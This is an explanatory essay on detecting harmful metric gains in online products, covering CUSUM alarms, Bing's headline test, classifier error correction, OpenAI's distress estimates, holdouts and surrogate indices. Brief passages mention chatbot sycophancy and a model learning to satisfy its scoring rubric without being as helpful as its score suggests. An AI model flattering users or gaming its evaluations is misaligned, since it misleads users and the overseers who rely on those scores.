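The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is quicker because it adds up small deviations. It keeps one running total for rises (*U*) and one for falls (*L*), both starting at zero:

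*z* = (today's value − usual value) ÷ standard deviation

*U* today = max(0, *U* yesterday + *z* − *k*)

*L* today = max(0, *L* yesterday − *z* − *k*)

The alarm goes off when either total exceeds a threshold *h*. Subtracting *k*, usually 0.5, each day stops ordinary noise from building up. Suppose a company's help-page chatbot normally has a containment rate of 70%, with a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. The company sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 4.

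| Day (invented figures) | Containment rate | *z* | *U* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69.1% | −0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 71.6% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 70.7% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 71.4% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 71.9% | 1.9 | 4.2: alarm | 0 |

No single day is even two standard deviations from normal, so a control chart would have given no warning. A company that calculated only *L* would have had no warning either. The alarm on day 7 gives the company a reason to check whether the bot has improved or the "speak to a person" button has disappeared.

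Watching for gains as well as losses doubles the number of false alarms, from about one every 336 days to one every 168 for each metric. The company can return to the old rate by raising *h* to about 4.7, which delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by roughly a day. That seems a small drawback. False alarms will be more frequent in practice, because real metrics change on weekends and holidays and grow over the long term. The operator has to compare each day's value with a forecast that allows for these patterns, or with a control group in an A/B test.

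### The Bing headline test

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, the idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. A few hours into the A/B test, a "revenue-too-high" alert went off.

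Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, like a system recording revenue twice or a page showing only advertisements because everything else on it has broken. This time the gain was real, and it held up when Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and key measures of users' experience did not get significantly worse.

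Nobody could have distinguished this change from the ranking bug by revenue alone, because the bug also raised revenue, by 30%. The evidence about users is imperfect too, because "not significantly worse" is the weak standard that non-inferiority tests are meant to replace. For example, longer headlines might have attracted clicks from people who mistook the advertisements for search results. The repeated tests make this less worrying, because a change that annoyed many people would probably have reduced their visits over time.

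Bing would have lost one of its most profitable ideas if it had automatically blocked every change that produced a gain this large, but releasing them all automatically would sooner or later have let a bug through.

### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman, is that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The law follows from how rare large effects are. Companies like Bing have already made most of the obvious improvements, so an ordinary change has little effect. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year but finds a simple change as profitable as the longer headlines only once every few years.

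Suppose that 98% of changes work in ordinary ways, and their effects on a metric average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. The other 2% work by unusual means, such as a bug, a harm or a breakthrough, and their effects have a standard deviation of 2%. If both kinds of effect follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a gain of *x* came from an unusual change:

0.02 × *f*(*x*; 2) ÷ [0.02 × *f*(*x*; 2) + 0.98 × *f*(*x*; 0.25)]

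Here *f*(*x*; *s*) is the height of a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*.

| Gain in the metric | Chance that it came from an unusual change |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.75% | 18% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% |

A gain of 1% is four standard deviations for an ordinary change but only half a standard deviation for an unusual one, so unusual changes account for nearly all large gains even though they are rare. A gain of 0.25% is seldom caused by a bug, but a team that sees a gain of 1% should find out what caused it before celebrating.

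The chance that something is wrong depends on how common bugs are. The 87% doesn't measure that chance, because it also includes breakthroughs. If Bing had one real gain of this size every three years and five bugs a year that produced a similar figure, 15 out of 16 alerts would be caused by bugs.

The table also assumes that the company measures each effect exactly. If the standard error is 0.3%, a measured gain of 1% has only about an 8% chance of coming from an unusual change, because most such results are ordinary effects inflated by chance. Repeating a small test is therefore worthwhile before investigating anything else, since a gain that came from luck will probably shrink.

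### How to investigate a gain

The investigation should start with the data. In *A Dirty Dozen* (2017), Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that the most common mistake in interpreting a metric may be to credit a new feature with a change that a bug caused. When Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones, the share of attempted calls that connected changed, although the new method should not have affected calls. Dmitriev and colleagues trace the change to telemetry loss, meaning that some usage data never reached the company. Investigators can catch many such faults by checking that the two groups being compared are the expected sizes and that each event appears in the logs once.

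The next step is to split the metric into its factors, as Bing did with queries. For a ratio, this means checking the numerator and denominator separately. When Microsoft's MSN website moved a block of links higher up its home page, the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%, because clicks rose by 74% while the number of times people saw the block rose by 200%. Revenue rose, and the team judged the change a success. Conversely, a bad change can improve a ratio. If a site hides a block of links where only determined readers will find it, the click rate may rise even though hardly anyone uses the links.

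Investigators should then find out which users account for the gain. Suppose a chatbot update raises the number of messages by 4% in a test. The company ranks users by how much they used the chatbot before the test, because ranking them by use during the test would let the update affect which users are compared.

| Invented figures, messages per user per week | Old version | New version | Share of the extra messages |
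|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 1% of users | 218 | 278 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 18.0 | 18.2 | 25% |
| All users | 20.0 | 20.8 | 100% |

Most people's use hardly changed, but one user in a hundred now sends 60 more messages a week. This raises the average slightly, which makes it look as if everyone likes the new version a little more. Some of these heavier users may be programmers who have found that the chatbot finally works, and others may be losing sleep to use it.

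Comparing heavy users with light ones isn't enough to explain an unexpected gain, because the two groups differ in many ways. *Introduction and Motivation* gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, whose subscribers were less likely to cancel if they had seen more error messages and crashes. This happened because heavy users see more crashes and are also less likely to cancel, not because crashes make people stay. Investigators should compare the heaviest users on the new version with the heaviest users on the old one.

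OpenAI had a warning about its heaviest users before the GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the four-week experiment with 981 people had given its safety researchers one idea, to suggest a break to users in very long sessions. Some colleagues doubted the study because of its size and loose design, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The study was weak evidence that heavy use causes harm, but it was surely good enough to justify reading some of the heaviest users' conversations.

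Somebody has to read a random sample of conversations. Complaints are no substitute, since a person who enjoys being flattered won't complain. The readers should see conversations from both versions in random order, without knowing which version produced each one, so that their expectations don't bias their judgments.

A small sample can reveal common problems but can miss rare ones. If 1% of conversations contain a certain problem, a reader who looks at 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Looking at 300 reduces this to 5%. For a problem that affects one message in 10,000, the reader would need to look at about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

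### Estimating rare problems with a classifier

Companies therefore use classifiers, programs that read every conversation and flag those that seem to contain a particular problem. A language model can do this job. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to review millions of conversations. The judges found problems that users had complained about, problems implied by a shift in the user's tone, and problems that users apparently hadn't noticed.

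Classifiers make mistakes, so the share of conversations they flag is not the share with the problem. Two numbers describe their accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, an analyst can correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

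Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.15% of users. The corrected rate is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.063%. Out of a million users, the classifier flags 1,500, of whom about 500 have the problem and 1,000 don't. It also misses about 125 users who have it.

A small change in the specificity greatly changes the estimated true rate. If the specificity were 99.95%, the true rate would be 0.125%, twice the rate at 99.9%. If the specificity were 99.85%, the true rate would be zero, and every flag would be a mistake. Experts would have to check about 100,000 unaffected users to measure a specificity of 99.9% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points.

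Having experts read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. In the example, a sample of 500 would show that about a third were real cases, give or take four percentage points. That removes most of the uncertainty about false positives. Missed cases are harder to estimate, because only about one in 8,000 unflagged users has the problem.

The correction matters less for comparing two versions of a product, because the same false positives occur in both, but they still make a change look smaller than it is. If an update raised the true rate from 0.06% to 0.09%, the observed rate would rise from 0.148% to 0.172%. The number of people affected would rise by half, but the dashboard would show an increase of 16%. This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for both versions, which may be wrong if the new model changes how people write.

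### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
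| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill or suicidal without it.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. It compares its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. But OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimates, so outsiders can't correct them for the classifier's errors. If 0.07% were the uncorrected rate from a classifier with 99.95% specificity and 80% sensitivity, the true rate would be about 0.025%. The true rate could also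 be higher than 0.07% if the classifier misses many people.

OpenAI reported in the same announcement that an update to GPT-5 had greatly improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress. In difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the new model's replies passed an automated test, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, though the different baselines mean the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI used its written descriptions of good and bad behaviour both to teach the model and to measure it, and a model can learn to satisfy a description without becoming as helpful as its score suggests. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better evidence, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

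These estimates would be most useful if OpenAI published them regularly. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of how many were in distress. OpenAI has also said that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. It has good reasons to improve its methods, but it could run the old classifier alongside the new one for a while, so that a change in the method isn't mistaken for a change in the users.

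### Privacy and the people who read flagged chats

Estimating how common a problem is requires much less intrusion than helping each person who has it. A company can make the estimate by running a classifier on a random sample and having experts read a few hundred conversations with the names removed. It has to scan everybody and know who they are to help individuals.

It also needs many more staff. If the classifier in the earlier example ran on 800 million users, it would flag 1.2 million a week, about 800,000 of them wrongly. If each reviewer handled 100 cases a day, reviewing them all would take 2,400 people. OpenAI had far fewer reviewers. One of them, Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center's report on the tiny group, which could not keep up with ChatGPT's darkest messages.

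OpenAI limits what it sends to reviewers. According to *Helping people when they need it most*, when OpenAI detects users planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts. OpenAI says its long-term plan is to encrypt conversations so that even the company can't read them, use fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and let human reviewers see only critical risks, such as threats to someone's life.

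That would improve privacy but make subtle harms harder to find. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user believes doesn't threaten anyone's life on any particular day, so no reviewer would see the conversation. The classifiers would also be difficult to check, since somebody has to read ordinary conversations to find what they miss. Asking users to volunteer their conversations would help a little, although the people with the most to hide are the least likely to agree.

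For now, people do read ordinary conversations, though mainly for another purpose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate possible replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. This work is separate from the safety reviews. The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter is meant to remove personal details, but OpenAI acknowledges that some get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Reading conversations is probably the best way to find flattery, which is a reason to tell users clearly that people read them.

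False alarms can also hurt people when a company acts on them. A mistaken message telling a parent that their child may be suicidal frightens the parent needlessly, and it may reveal something the child had good reason to keep private. A company can reduce such mistakes by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more children in danger.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts. The assessment recorded two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings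 and defended its process for linking accounts. A system that misses explicit messages is unlikely to do well with hints, although the scripted messages may differ from what a real teenager would write. A low number of alerts is therefore not evidence that few teenagers are in trouble.

### Changes too gradual to trigger an alarm

An alarm on gains works best when a metric jumps. Many alarms compare each day with the recent past to allow for growth, which makes them poor at detecting slow changes. Suppose the help-page chatbot's containment rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day because its questions become slightly more tiresome with each update. Each day's rate is then, on average, only 0.29 standard deviations above the mean of the previous 28 days. CUSUM subtracts 0.5 standard deviations a day, so its total seldom builds up. After a year the rate has risen from 70% to 77%, quite possibly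 without an alarm.

With a fixed baseline of 70%, the alarm would go off within about seven weeks. But it would also go off if the bot were slowly getting better, and in a growing business nearly every metric eventually leaves its old range. The company could use both baselines and, once or twice a year, investigate the metric that has moved furthest from its fixed baseline, whether the change looks good or bad.

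Harm can also build up over one person's conversations. Someone may ask about a mathematical idea on Monday and believe by the end of the month that they have discovered a secret the government wants to suppress. A classifier that reads each message separately may flag none of them. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related context from earlier messages. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A summary that wrongly describes someone as unstable could affect how ChatGPT treats them later.

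Such summaries help most when a recognisable sign of danger eventually appears. They are less useful for someone who becomes a little lonelier each month, because that person may never mention it in a message.

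## Long-term comparison groups and short-term stand-ins

A company can detect gradual harm by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version long enough to compare them with everyone else. Because holdouts take months or years, companies also try to predict long-term results from short-term measures called surrogates. These predictions are often good, but they are least reliable for changes that raise a metric by harming people.

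### Why a two-week test can get the sign wrong

A change can have an immediate effect and a slower one in the opposite direction. Suppose a website shows more advertisements. Clicks rise by 2% at once, but users gradually learn to ignore the advertisements, which will eventually cost the site 5% of its clicks. If half of the remaining learning happens every 30 days, the effect on day *t* is

2% − 5% × (1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ 30))

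| Day (invented figures) | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9% |
| 14 | +0.6% |
| 30 | −0.5% |
| 90 | −2.4% |
| 180 | −2.9% |

A two-week test would measure an average gain of about 1.3%, and the effect would turn negative eight days after the test ended.

The speed of learning in this example is realistic. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

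An early gain can also come from confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test in which Microsoft changed a button on its MSN home page to open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks rose, then fell back day by day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users further.

Complete reversals seem to be rare, however. Most of the workshop's participants did not regard them as a common problem, and Microsoft once looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The participants also thought that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. But they named exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of content, "hyper monetization" in games, and some pricing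 experiments. Lowering quality and pressing players to spend more are ways of raising a metric at users' expense, so the low overall rate of reversals is not very reassuring about the changes that matter most here. Systematic evidence is also scarce, since companies seldom run long experiments and mostly reserve them for major changes.

### Google's study of ads and user learning

Google's search advertising group wanted to know whether poor ads taught people to ignore ads in general, an effect it called ads blindness. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer didn't answer the question. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that learned effects are small, while the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system. A drop in clicks after three months might therefore come from learning,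 the season or another update.

They solved this by comparing people who were seeing the same version but had different histories. After several months of an A/B test, they put both groups on the same version. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had seen earlier. They learned nothing from this method until the end, so they added another group, which they selected anew every day.

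| Group | Version before today | Version today |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term group | New, for weeks or months | New |
| Daily group | Almost always old | New |
| Control group | Old | Old |

The difference between the daily group and the control group is the immediate effect. The difference between the long-term group and the daily group is the learned effect, because both see the new version today but only the long-term group is used to it.

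Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly this curve:

learned effect after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*rt*))

*L* is the final effect and *r* is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. Once analysts know *r*, they can estimate *L* before the learning is complete.

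The learned effect can then correct the short-term revenue figure. Revenue per search is the number of advertisements multiplied by the clicks per advertisement and the price per click. A short test captures the immediate change in all three, and learning then alters the clicks:

long-term change in revenue = (1 + immediate change) × (1 + *L*) − 1

If extra advertisements raise revenue by 6% immediately but people eventually click 8% less, the company ends up with 1.06 × 0.92 ≈ 0.975 of its original revenue, a loss of 2.5%. This assumes that people search as often as before. If the advertisements drive some of them away, the company loses more.

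Each study took about three months, so Google also built a model to predict the learned effect from measures available immediately. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same research, reports that blindness depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages they led to. In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. The learned effects were especially strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on these advertisements, say the cut benefited both users and the business.

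Other companies can't assume they would gain as much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users that hiding 82% of the advertisements raised time on the platform by only 6%. Perhaps most people had learned to scroll past advertisements. But at Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of playing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months, according to research that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Even a two-month test would have been too short to measure the full effects.

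### When less of something led to more use

Facebook once tested sending people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Use of the app fell at first, and a normal test would have ended there. The team suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. By then use had risen above that of the comparison group, and users were more satisfied, according to the company's account quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Instagram later found a quicker way to send fewer notifications, by estimating which ones caused a visit rather than which ones people would click. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

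Removing poor content can have a similar effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some of its quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of ads, for a random group of users. These users viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

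Bing also made some users' results worse to test its assumption that people visit a bad search engine less often. These users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

In all these cases, the company's interest eventually matched the users', so a longer test of ordinary metrics was enough to detect the harm. A longer test won't be enough for people who regret watching late at night but keep doing it. A holdout can detect that harm only if the company also asks people about their sleep, or whether they meant to stay so long.

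### How large and how long a holdout should be

The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the smaller group. If *s* is the standard deviation of the metric across users, the standard error of the difference is

*s* × √(1 ÷ people in the holdout + 1 ÷ people outside it)

A comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 150% of the average, which is plausible for a measure like visits, where a few people are very active.

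| Users of the service | Share held out | People held out | Difference it has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million | 0.42% |
| 100 million | 5% | 5 million | 0.19% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 4.2% |
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 1.4% |

With 1% of its users held out, the larger service would easily detect the 4% loss from the 20 releases in the earlier example, but the service with a million users could miss it.

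Collis says in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and uses a holdout to measure their cumulative effect. Since 2013, it has also shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016. More commonly, according to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms compare users who received a team's new features over six to 12 months with a holdout that received none of them. This comparison will show whether the features did harm as a whole, but not which one was responsible. To find out, the company would have to withdraw individual features from random groups.

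A holdout also compares one version of a product with another, so it can't show whether people would be better off with neither. Researchers tried to measure that in the experiments that paid people to give up Facebook or ChatGPT.

### Lost users and contaminated groups

People leave during a long experiment, and counting only those who remain can make a loss look like a gain. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people use an app for an average of ten hours per person a month. One group gets a new version, which drives away 100 light users who averaged two hours. That group's total use falls from 10,000 hours to 9,800, but the average among the remaining 900 people rises to 10.9. The company should therefore keep everyone in the group to which it first assigned them, and count those who left as using the app for zero hours.

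Sometimes people stay but the company loses track of them. A website that identifies visitors by cookies may put someone in a different group after they clear their cookies or buy a new phone. If 10% of people lose their cookie each month, about 53% will still have the original after six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Each group then contains many people who have spent time in the other, which makes a harmful change look milder than it is.

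The groups can also affect each other. Most ranking systems learn from everybody's clicks, so behavior in one group changes the results in the other. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023) demonstrated this at Amazon in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*. They tested a change that showed shoppers more new products in order to learn which were good. When they assigned users at random, purchases changed by −0.02%, which was not significant. The control group also benefited, because products that did well in the other group soon rose in its results. When the researchers instead assigned search queries at random, so that everyone searching for the same thing got the same version, purchases rose by 0.66%.

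Contamination of this kind usually makes two versions look more alike, so it can hide harm as well as benefit. For example, people held out of Facebook's 2018 ranking change would still have seen the angrier posts that political parties wrote in response, so the comparison would have missed that part of the harm. A company could reduce the problem by assigning whole regions or groups of friends to one version, but it would then have far fewer units to compare, which would make its estimates less precise.

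### The cost and ethics of holding people back

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that a long holdout uses up users whom other teams want for their own tests and can delay a product's development. Engineers also have to keep the old version working, which for a chatbot means running an old model alongside the new one.

The ethical objection to holdouts is that the people in them may miss real improvements. If nobody knows whether a new feed is better or worse, being in the holdout is as likely to protect someone as to deprive them, and a random comparison is a reasonable way to find out. But a company shouldn't withhold a known safety fix, such as a security patch or a better response to suicidal messages, just to preserve the comparison. Facebook's experiment with weaker quality rules is harder to judge. It produced unusually good evidence that the rules worked,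 but it exposed people to more clickbait for two years, probably without their knowledge.

Drug trials deal with this by having an independent committee review interim results and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. A company could appoint such a committee for a long holdout and agree beforehand on how much harm would end the holdout.

### The surrogate index

Few teams will wait a year before releasing a feature. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the long-term effect from short-term results. The method uses two datasets. The historical data include short-term measures, such as how much people used a service in their first two weeks, and the long-term outcome, such as how long they stayed subscribed. The experimental data include the same short-term measures and which version each person got, but not the long-term outcome,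 because it hasn't happened yet.

1. Use the historical data to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and from facts known about people beforehand. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average in the treatment group. The result is the estimated long-term effect.

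Suppose each extra day of use in the first fortnight predicts 0.10 more months of subscription, and each finished film predicts 0.05 more. A new recommender raises use by 0.2 days and lowers finished films by 0.1. The estimated effect on subscription length is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015 months. The weights come from data, so nobody has to guess how to weigh finished films against days of use.

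To state the assumptions in symbols, let *W* be the version a person gets, *S* the short-term measures, *X* the facts known beforehand and *Y* the long-term outcome. *Y*(1) is the outcome the person would have with the new version, and *Y*(0) is the outcome with the old one. *S*(1) and *S*(0) are defined the same way. *P* is the group the person is in, either the experiment (*E*) or the historical data. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

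- Unconfoundedness: *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, *P* = *E*. Among similar people, which version someone got has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, *P* = *E*. Once we know someone's short-term measures, knowing which version they got tells us nothing more about their long-term outcome.
- Comparability: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. People with the same short-term measures and background have the same range of long-term outcomes in the experiment as in the historical data.

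Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend. It fails if the new version affects the long-term outcome in any way that the short-term measures don't capture. Athey and colleagues point out that it can't be tested with the two data sets, because neither records both the version and the long-term outcome.

They checked the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results at four sites. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, they came close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of programme. This is sensible because success with job training is little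 evidence that two weeks of clicks can predict outcomes over a year.

### The test on 200 Netflix experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tried a simple version of the surrogate index at Netflix. The tests had 1,098 treatment groups, all with changes to the personalisation algorithms. The team used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the decisions that the predicted and actual averages would have led to, assuming that Netflix releases a change if the gain is statistically significant.

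Decisions based on the index matched those based on 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed at 63 days (the precision). Of all the changes that passed at 63 days, 65% also passed on the index (the recall). No change that passed on the index significantly harmed the metric.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The precision and recall imply that only about 10% of the changes passed at 63 days, so a rule that never released anything would have agreed about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, or 22% of the period. Nor is 63 days very long, since Facebook's weaker quality rules still looked good after one month and Pandora's effects kept growing well after two months.

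Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would still gain from shorter tests. With 65% recall, it would need about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, but cutting tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. This is a good argument about missed improvements, but it applies less to rare, serious harms, because running four times as many tests also gives four times as many harmful changes a chance to get through.

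Netflix has since refined its method. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to compare a new short-term metric with the old one, then adopted the new metric and calculated it for 257 tests. All the tests were attempts to increase engagement within the product. Choosing similar tests makes the metric more accurate for that purpose, but Netflix would need new evidence before using it to evaluate something like a price rise.

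Participants in the 2026 workshop were cautious about complicated surrogates. They said that the short-term version of the metric a company cares about is often hard to beat, and that managers distrust an index when nobody can explain why it moved. They also preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary records of user behaviour. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily both this week and next year, so estimates based on these records overstate how much an extra hour this week will increase use next year. At Pandora, several methods based on such records sometimes got the sign of the long-term effect wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to correct for hidden differences between users, but the correction requires its own assumptions.

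### The surrogate paradox and the CAST trial

A treatment can improve a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes but still make the outcome itself worse, and in the best-known case the treatment killed people. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

A heart attack can leave the heart producing extra beats, and patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, the patients had all survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before the main comparison, doctors checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the surrogate measure, the number of extra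 beats, had already improved in the patients they went on to study.

In 1991, Echt and colleagues published the main report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It gives the deaths over an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
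| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the patients on the drugs had died at the same rate as those on placebo, about 37 fewer would have died. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They kept testing a third, moricizine, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they ended that trial early too, because more patients were dying.

Extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs removed the extra beats without repairing the damage, and they disturbed the heart's rhythm in ways that could be fatal. A doctor who looked only at heart recordings would have thought the treatment was working.

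*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Here *Y*¹ and *S*¹ are a person's outcome and surrogate with the treatment, and *Y*⁰ and *S*⁰ are their values without it. Higher values of the outcome and surrogate are better, and *a* is 0 or 1.

- A better surrogate goes with a better outcome: P(*Y*ᵃ > *y* | *S*ᵃ = *s*) increases with *s*.
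- The treatment improves the surrogate, or at least never worsens it, at every level: P(*S*¹ > *s*) ≥ P(*S*⁰ > *s*) for all *s*.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment do at least as well: P(*Y*¹ > *y* | *S*¹ = *s*) ≥ P(*Y*⁰ > *y* | *S*⁰ = *s*) for all *s*.

CAST violated the last condition, because a patient with few extra beats was in more danger if a drug had reduced them. Short-term data can never confirm this condition, because checking it requires the outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) offers a partial solution when an earlier study measured both surrogate and outcome but a new one has only the surrogate. It estimates the risk of a paradox if the relationship between the two has changed, though someone still has to judge how large a change is plausible.

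Even when a surrogate is safe on average, it can improve for some people while their actual outcomes get worse. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that puts bounds on how many people this could affect. Such bounds would matter for a chatbot that helps most users and harms a few.

### Why harmful changes are the hardest to predict

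A surrogate learned from past data works when a new change affects the short-term measure in the same way as past changes did. For example, if people used to watch more because the videos were better, extra watching was a good sign. The old relationship no longer applies when a new change increases watching through clickbait.

In an invented example, people who watch an extra hour in the first fortnight watch 0.5 hours more per fortnight a year later. The early watching causes only 0.1 hours of that increase. The other 0.4 hours arises because people with more free time watch more in both periods. The company now tests two kinds of clickbait, both of which also make people trust the app less.

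| Invented figures, hours per user | Mild clickbait | Strong clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Extra watching in the first fortnight | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Predicted effect a year later | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Real effect of the early watching | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Effect of lost trust | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| True effect a year later | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The prediction has the wrong sign in both cases and is more favourable for the version that does more damage. A company that releases whatever scores highest would choose the strong clickbait.

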